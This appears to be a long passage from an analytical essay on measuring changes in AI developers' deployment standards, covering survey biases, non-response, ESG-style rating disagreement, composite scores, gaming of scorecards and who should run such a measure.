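A developer can also give a wrong answer because its own assessment is wrong. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressure" under the old policy. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that, within two years, its models would cross thresholds that called for protection against state-backed attacks. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. That prospect was behind the pressure, reported by Gallagher, to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

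One episode gives some support to Karnofsky's view that no unreasonable calls resulted. In May 2025, Anthropic faced real doubt about the level of risk and chose caution. It switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

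But those safeguards were within its reach. The next set would have been far more burdensome, and Anthropic changed the policy before it had to make that decision. The episode also shows how widely people can honestly disagree about a risk. If a year of research can't establish whether a risk is high or low, a tester under pressure could choose the convenient answer without being plainly unreasonable.

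Karnofsky's testimony is valuable because it is awkward for his employer, but he had pushed to replace the old policy for about a year, which gave him a reason to stress its faults. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, endorses the harsher conclusion that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, self-governance has failed, even if gracefully. Whether or not that is right, outsiders can't tell a fair finding that a model is below a threshold from one made under pressure.

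Developers have an incentive to bias whichever judgement decides whether they can release a model. Under a pause rule, that judgement is the finding about capabilities. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept the pause and relied on its exception for reckless competitors, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk. Observers should therefore expect a developer's reported risk to change when it changes such a rule, even if its models are no more dangerous. A developer that starts declaring thresholds crossed soon after it removes the penalty for crossing them may only have become more candid. Outside testers can help expose the bias if they record their own verdict before they see the developer's.

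### Moving reference points and partial views

A respondent's idea of "strict" changes as practice changes. If Heron's developer once tested models for a month, then tested one for a week and the next for ten days, its staff may forget the month, come to think of ten days as thorough, and report a tightening. That would be true of the latest change but not of the change since the month-long tests. Standards can also feel strict because competitors have become laxer, or because models have become more dangerous and the same rule now stops more of them. All three effects make standards sound stricter than they are. A sign of this problem would be a developer that repeatedly answers "tightened" but rates its standards as no stricter than at the start. The fixed date and fixed scenario in the questionnaire guard against this problem.

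Respondents also know only part of what their company does. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff disagreed about the aim of the security standard they were working towards. Some thought it should stop even a sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others had a less demanding standard in mind. The two groups could have given honest but contradictory answers if asked whether the company met its standard.

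Karnofsky describes different teams putting filters into the product, updating them, dealing with customers' complaints, and deciding which customers to exempt. If the exemptions team began granting exemptions more freely, the executive who signs the survey might not know. Official answers will therefore be biased towards "unchanged" when practice changes at a lower level, but staff answers could err in either direction.

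Staff can also misunderstand the policy. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky says Anthropic could always revise it. Wide disagreement between colleagues, or an official answer that changes when a new person signs the form, suggests respondents are describing different parts of the company. The survey body should record which teams the signatory consulted.

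### The developers that don't answer

Suppose five of nine developers answer a survey. Three have tightened their standards, one has left them unchanged and one has eased them, so the net percentage is (3 − 1) ÷ 5, or +40%. The true figure for all nine lies between −22%, if the other four all eased, and +67%, if they all tightened.

**lowest = (tightened − eased − missing) ÷ all developers**

**highest = (tightened − eased + missing) ÷ all developers**

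The figure would be (3 − 1 − 4) ÷ 9, or −22%, if all four missing developers eased, and (3 − 1 + 4) ÷ 9, or +67%, if all four tightened, so the survey doesn't show the direction of change. If just two of them eased and the other two were unchanged, the true figure would be zero.

This problem rarely arose with banks. Lown and colleagues reported in 2000 that the loan officer survey had a response rate of very nearly 100%. If one bank out of sixty doesn't respond, the two limits are about 3 points apart, compared with 89 points in the example.

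Five out of nine is also the actual response to the Institute's summer 2026 survey. The scores below run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

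The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83 compared with 0.58 for the rest. The gap is partly circular, because the Institute counts answering the survey as one of its 37 indicators and the panel uses the answers as evidence. Still, it would be rash to assume that the companies that didn't answer resemble those that did. Non-response probably makes the industry look stricter than it is. Its effect on measured change is less clear, since a company with hardly any standards has little to loosen.

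xAI failed to submit the form for the first time since the Index's first edition. In the same edition it fell from fourth place to seventh. Silence may have cost it some marks, or whatever lowered its grade may have made it less willing to answer. The total hides its departure, because five companies had also answered in the winter edition, so another must have taken xAI's place.

Developers dropping out of the survey can also create a false trend. Suppose six developers answer one round, and three report tightening, one no change and two easing, for a net figure of +17%. If one of the two that eased drops out of the next round and the other five repeat their answers, the net figure rises to +40%. The survey body should calculate each change using only the developers that answered both rounds, and publish the limits for the whole group beside it.

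Public evidence can narrow the range. If the record of releases and frameworks showed that one of the four missing developers had loosened its standards and another hadn't changed them, only two would remain unknown, and the range would shrink to between −11% and +33%. The survey body could also send non-respondents a single question instead of the whole form. A legal duty to answer would eliminate non-response, but it would probably make developers fear the regulator again.

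### Staff who choose to answer

Anonymous staff surveys have a similar problem, but the direction of the bias is harder to guess. Suppose Heron's developer has 200 testers and cut short the tests of 20 of them. If half of those 20 are angry enough to answer, and a tenth of the other 180 answer, the survey gets 28 responses and 36% of them report a shortened test, when the true share is 10%. If the affected testers are frightened instead, and only one of them answers, the survey shows about 5%. Anyone who resigned over the shortened tests may not receive the survey.

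The limits that allow for missing answers are too wide to help much here. Ten testers reported shortened tests and 172 did not answer, so the true share of testers whose tests were shortened could be anywhere from 5% to 91%.

Comparing survey rounds removes some of the bias if the same sorts of people answer each time, but a public incident could change who answers by prompting worried staff to respond. If people who answer at once differ from those who answer only after several reminders, the results may be biased, because the late group is probably more like the people who never answer. Inviting a random sample of staff and following up persistently is better than circulating an open link, and the sample should include people who left during the period.

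### Remedies and their limits

There is little evidence that developers who fear the regulator would answer more honestly if a third party collected their answers confidentially. Lown and colleagues say that bankers had little to fear, since the Federal Reserve would share individual answers with supervisors only in extreme circumstances, yet the early answers still look biased. By the time Bassett and colleagues wrote, staff who directly supervised banks couldn't see the answers. Their paper cites a study that found little sign of bias in what banks said about their capital. But their own index shows a small average tightening over two decades, and they accept that some banks may not want to appear lax.

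An AI survey body could at least be independent of the regulator, unlike the Federal Reserve, which regulates banks it surveys. It should tell developers exactly who will see their answers and what legal order could force it to disclose them. Confidentiality would not correct for moving reference points, partial knowledge or a risk assessment that staff have already distorted.

Checkable questions help with more of the biases, because a developer that answers falsely risks being caught. Suppose an auditor checks two of a developer's eight factual answers, chosen at random each round. A developer that gives one false answer every round has a 25% chance of being caught in any one round and a 68% chance of being caught at least once in four. A company that already has outside reviewers could ask them to do this. Anthropic, for example, has a third party review its main procedural commitments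 every year. But developers may take care over whatever the auditor measures and neglect the rest. A developer could give outsiders 21 days with a model, as promised, but withhold the tools they need.

Indirect questioning protects employees even from the body running the survey. Each employee is asked whether their team skipped a planned test, then tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the total can be used to estimate how many employees were on teams that skipped a test. If 55% answer "yes", about 50 points come from employees who got heads. The other 5 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 10% of staff were on a team that skipped a planned test.

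The coin adds a lot of noise. To estimate a true rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points, a researcher needs about 1,500 responses, compared with about 140 if people answer a direct question honestly. Some people who toss heads will also refuse to say "yes" to something they didn't do. The method might suit a survey of staff across the whole industry, but it would rarely work for one company, and it is useless for the developers' official answers. If none of nine developers had eased its standards, the estimated share that had would usually fall between −33% and +33%.

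## Combining measures that disagree

SaferAI, for which Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve safety frameworks, scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman alone, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute also put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta in summer 2026. Anyone combining these measures first has to find out why they disagree, because averaging them would give Meta a score that none of the three raters would defend.

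### Why ratings disagree

Investors have had the same problem for longer with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

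Berg and his co-authors trace the disagreement to three sources. Agencies differ in scope when, for example, one covers lobbying and another doesn't. They differ in measurement when both cover labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases. They differ in weight when they agree on the facts but not on how much each one matters. To separate these sources, the researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. They then recalculated pairs of ratings using only shared categories and identical weights, so any remaining gap had to come from measurement.

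On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but these shares varied a lot between pairs of agencies. Scope explained 81% of the gap between KLD and MSCI, while measurement explained 79% of the gap between Moody's and Refinitiv.

This analysis won't work for AI developers because nine companies are too few to estimate the weights. But a rough version is possible because SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both publish scores by category.

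| Rater | Category | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Risk identification | 22% | 23% |
| SaferAI | Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 27% |
| SaferAI | Risk treatment | 27% | 20% |
| SaferAI | Risk governance | 11% | 15% |
| AI Lab Watch | Testing for dangerous capabilities | 29% | 6% |
| AI Lab Watch | Preparing for models that scheme | 8% | 2% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety research | 52% | 25% |
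| AI Lab Watch | Preventing misuse | 4% | 0% |
| AI Lab Watch | Protecting weights and code | 5% | 0% |
| AI Lab Watch | Sharing information on risks | 13% | 0% |
| AI Lab Watch | Planning | 26% | 0% |

The last two rows come from a July 2025 copy of the scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), and the other AI Lab Watch rows come from a later copy.

SaferAI's ranking depends on how it weights its four categories. It counts them equally, but if it counted risk treatment double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. The current one-point lead is therefore best read as a tie. Weights can't explain the disagreement with AI Lab Watch, however. Meta scores at least 15% in every SaferAI category, so no weighting could bring its total down to 5%. Nor could reweighting AI Lab Watch's categories put Meta ahead, because it is behind in all of them.

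Scope explains some of the gap, since SaferAI scores only frameworks and AI Lab Watch also gives credit for published research. But even without research, the simple average of the other six AI Lab Watch categories is 14% for Google DeepMind and 1% for Meta. Most of the gap seems to come from how the two sources score companies. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stein-Perlman looked at what the companies had done. A developer that promises thorough tests but publishes few of them will score well on commitments and badly on actions.

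One could object that promises and actions are different subjects, which would make this a difference in scope after all. Berg and his co-authors faced the same difficulty. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all the disagreement to scope. Under either label, SaferAI's score belongs with the evidence on written standards, and most of AI Lab Watch's score belongs with the evidence on conduct.

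Raters can disagree even when they assess the same things. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks separately, under the same four headings as SaferAI. In its winter 2025 edition, the Institute gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, while SaferAI scored the two almost equally. By summer 2026, the Institute's grades were C for Google DeepMind and C- for Meta.

Ratings that disagree this much can still be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that even noisy ESG scores contain information, especially about stock returns. The AI raters also agree on some things. SaferAI and the Institute both rank Anthropic first, and Anthropic has the highest average across AI Lab Watch's categories.

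### One index or a table

Critics usually underrate the case for a composite index, which combines several indicators into one number. A single number is easy to remember and report, so a company's board is more likely to hear about it. If several indicators measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cancels some of the noise. An operator who has to publish the weights also has to state which indicators matter most, whereas someone reading a table of separate indicators can favour one without saying so.

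When Stein-Perlman launched his revised scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then had so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and that a more cautious design would convey less. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant and got no answer. That question is hard to answer for any composite score, because scoring 37% doesn't mean a developer is 37% of the way to being safe.

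The main weakness of a composite is that opposite changes cancel out, so the total can hide them. Google DeepMind's overall score from the Institute barely moved between winter 2025 and summer 2026, from 2.08 to 2.01, while its grade for safety frameworks fell from C+ to C and its grade for information sharing rose from C to B-.

Converting a composite score into a letter grade can also make a tiny change look large. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C.

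For deployment standards, a short table of separate indicators is better than a composite score. The main series measure different things (what a developer has written, what it does, what it discloses and what people think of it), so the differences between them are informative. Composites make more sense within a series, for example to combine the number of outside testers with the number of days each had. The Institute's practice of printing domain grades beneath the overall grade is a reasonable compromise, provided readers look at both.

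### One developer, five findings

Suppose an observer follows Heron's developer through two half-years and asks a panel of experts to grade a file of evidence from each, on the Institute's scale of 0 to 4.3. The findings are as follows.

| Series | First half | Second half | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | No release until the model passes | The developer will "consider further measures" | Looser |
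| Release record: restrictions | 2 of 6 models above the biology threshold | 5 of 6 | Stricter |
| Release record: outside tests | 2 tested, 3 not, 1 undisclosed | 5 tested, 1 not | Stricter |
| Disclosures | 12 of 20 listed items published | 16 of 20 | Fuller |
| Survey answer | – | "Unchanged" | Unchanged |
| Expert grade | 2.3 | 2.0 | Lower |

The simplest composite scores each series +1 for a stricter or fuller result, −1 for a looser or lower one and 0 for no change, then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For example, an observer might call any total above +20 a tightening and any total below −20 a loosening.

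| Series | Score | Equal weights | Mostly text | Mostly releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | −1 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Release record | +1 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Disclosures | +1 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Survey answer | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert grade | −1 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | | 0 | −30 | +30 |

The same five findings produce "no change", "looser" or "tighter", depending on the weights. Weights explained little of the disagreement between ESG agencies, but they explain all of it here because the observers accept the same findings. The total is the weight on releases and disclosures minus the weight on text and the expert grade. Equal weights give a total of zero, which is misleading because a developer that had changed nothing would get the same total.

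The choice of series matters as much as their weights. An observer might reasonably leave out disclosures, because a developer can be open without being strict. With the other four series weighted at 25 each, the total falls from 0 to −25 and the verdict changes from "no change" to "looser".

The series also overlap. Experts read the framework before they grade the developer, so one weakened clause could lower both the text score and the grade, and a composite would count it twice. Berg and his co-authors found a related problem in ESG ratings. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in the others, and this rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Six domain grades from one panel therefore give less information than six independent grades would.

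A rule that gives each series its own job avoids most of these problems. The observer should fix it before seeing any results.

1. Judge the written standard from the framework text alone, starting with a short list of crucial commitments. If those move in opposite directions, call the written standard mixed.
2. Judge the applied standard from the release record alone, comparing models with similar test results. Report a change only if it affects at least two models and survives the least favourable assumption about undisclosed cases.
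3. Use disclosures to work out how wide the range of uncertainty is. Don't count them as tightening.
4. Use the survey answer and the expert grade as checks. If either contradicts the verdict from step 1 or 2, look for the reason and publish what you find.
5. If the written and applied standards moved the same way, or only one of them moved, report that direction. If they moved in opposite directions, report "mixed". If the evidence can't settle one of them, report "cannot tell" overall, and still publish the verdict on the other.

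The written standard of Heron's developer is looser because it replaced a firm bar on release with a promise to consider one. The number of models released with restrictions rose from two in the first half to five in the second. Outsiders tested at most three models in the first half, counting the undisclosed case as a test, and five in the second. If the two sets of models were similar, the applied standard is stricter and the overall verdict is "mixed". Customers and regulators would want to know both that the developer has become more careful in practice and that its written standard now allows it to be less careful later.

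The expert grade needs a check for rater drift, a change over time in how severely experts grade the same conduct. If the panel regrades the first-half file and now gives it a 2.0 too, the fall in the grade is not evidence that the developer's standards changed.

The survey answer is more troublesome because the developer says it would have made the same decision about the same model at both dates. The observer therefore rechecks the test results and finds that every second-half model helped volunteers far more than any first-half model did. The developer's old rule might always have restricted models that dangerous. Without comparable models, step 2 can't produce a verdict, so the applied standard and the overall result are both "cannot tell".

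"Cannot tell" would also be right if the developer had kept quiet about three more of the first-half tests, since it might then have had five models tested in both periods. But the observer should always say what evidence would settle the question, because otherwise "cannot tell" becomes an easy way to avoid annoying anyone. Here that evidence would be the developer's internal record of how it treated one borderline model in each half-year.

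A chart should show "mixed" and "cannot tell" in different colours, because a developer with a mixed result has changed in ways the observer can describe.

### Publishing the result

An operator should freeze its codebook, the written instructions for coders, before it looks at the new evidence. The first version will rarely be right. Zhu's first round of coding raised six questions that the original codebook hadn't settled, so Zhu answered them in a second version, froze it and recoded the disputed rows. An operator that runs a regular measure could test its codebook on evidence from an old half-year, where nobody has a stake in the result.

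When an operator does have to change its method, it should calculate at least one earlier period with both the old and new methods. SaferAI's ratings show why. Its first round assessed all public documents, including system cards and research, while the next assessed only frameworks. Semafor described the two rounds as the same analysis, reporting that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024 and that Meta had since overtaken it. Meta's framework may well have improved, but the narrower scope would have helped Meta anyway if its research and system cards were weaker than Google DeepMind's.

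Every published verdict should state the document versions it is based on and the operator's cutoff date for evidence. SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic, the highest of the twelve, applies to version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the commitment to pause, so nobody should quote it as a score for the current version.

The operator should publish a range beside each best estimate. For the release record, the range comes from the undisclosed cases. For expert grades, it could run from the panel's lowest grade to its highest. The Institute keeps each of its seven reviewers' grades confidential to protect them from pressure, but it could publish the lowest and highest without names. Readers would then know whether the reviewers behind a 2.0 gave similar grades or disagreed widely.

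Mistakes are certain in a project of this size, so the operator should keep a dated list of corrections and leave the original figures available. Publishing the coding sheet with a script that recalculates every total from it, as Zhu does, lets anyone correct a row and see whether the verdict changes.

Developers should see their own entries about two weeks before publication, because they know facts that outsiders don't, and some apparent lapses will turn out to be tests that the observer missed. A developer should be able to correct facts by supplying evidence that the operator can publish or at least inspect, and to add a short reply beside any judgement it disputes. It shouldn't be able to delay publication or change the rule. Large companies have more staff to write objections, so without some protection their entries would improve more than those of small ones. Publishing every request,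 including rejected ones, would let readers see this advantage.

### When developers start writing for the score

Once customers or officials pay attention to a measure, developers have a reason to improve their score in the easiest way, which for a score based on documents is to edit the documents. SaferAI publishes a checklist for each of its 65 criteria and suggestions for how each developer could improve. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its peers' strongest provision on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. A competent policy team could write most of that text in a few weeks without anyone running more tests.

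The criteria also reward the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. A developer could score well for a precise capability threshold that it had set far too high, or for a commitment that it then ignored. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives whose pay depends on a rating may similarly "hit the target" but "miss the point".

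Developers may instead respond to public scores by behaving better, or at least by explaining themselves more. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. More companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in winter 2025 than in the summer before. The overall score the Institute gives Meta has risen in each of the last two editions, from 1.06 in summer 2025 to 1.32 a year later, and the Institute praises the additional detail in Meta's framework.

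This evidence is encouraging but limited. Companies were also preparing for legal deadlines in the EU and the United States, which may have influenced them more than any grade did. The new version of Meta's framework allows the company to release high-risk models under certain conditions, while the previous version banned their release. xAI stopped answering the survey after it received poor marks.

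Writing a framework to please a rater can still do some good. In California, officials can enforce a firm commitment even if the developer copied it from a competitor to earn a higher rating. The most worrying kind of gaming is therefore vague text that covers every heading on a checklist but commits the company to nothing. Raters can discourage it by giving little credit for wording such as "may" and "as appropriate", as SaferAI already does.

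Keeping the series separate also helps to expose gaming. If a developer's framework score jumps while its testing times, restrictions and departures stay the same for a year, the new text probably hasn't changed the developer's practice much. A composite score would rise without showing that the other measures had stayed the same.

Having several raters also makes gaming harder, but it has a drawback. Berg and his co-authors argue in *Aggregate Confusion* that conflicting ratings discourage companies from improving, because no one can tell which actions will earn credit. Yet in the 2023 paper, Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising the ratings, since that would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that firms could manipulate. The best solution is probably to standardise the facts developers report, but not how raters judge them. If every developer reported days of outside testing in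 the same way, raters could still disagree about how many days are enough, but a developer would know that more days could only help.

### Who should run the measure

An operator needs access to information, independence from the companies and enough continuity to produce a long series. No existing type of organisation has all three.

Regulators can have the best access, because a legislature can require developers to answer them. Government bodies that rely on cooperation get less. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. Regulators also have a fairly secure budget and a legal reason to continue. Their independence is more doubtful, even if developers have no power over them, because an agency that publishes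 a record of deployment decisions would have to classify its own government's orders as tightening or loosening. The US government, for example, has ordered a developer to suspend access to models.

Independent institutes can publish harsh verdicts quickly, but they depend on voluntary answers, and some have interests of their own. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third of the twelve with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42 may deserve the score, but someone else should have graded its framework. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, so its overall grade partly measures whether companies share a political position, which is legitimate to campaign for but isn't a deployment standard.

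Academics usually publish their methods in the most detail, and their careers depend less on either the industry or its critics, but they have no better access to the companies. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers had to prepare the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A university team may also lose interest in a measure once it stops leading to new papers, which is roughly when the time series becomes useful.

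AI Lab Watch shows how quickly a good source can stop. Its launch post described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person, Stein-Perlman. That made it about as independent as a scorecard can be, but he called the scores and weights largely judgement calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". As of September 2025 he was no longer maintaining the site, though he said he might return or hand it to someone else. The scorecard therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's version 3.0, GPT-6 Astra or any of the pauses of 2026. Because it relied so heavily on his judgement, a successor who scored those events couldn't simply continue the series.

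In the most promising arrangement, a regulator would require developers to supply the facts and would store them. An independent institute or university team, with a contract and funding for at least five years, would apply the rule and publish the verdicts. That institute or team should deposit its archive, codebook and coders' notes with a second organisation from the start. If another group has to take over, both should code the same half-year separately.
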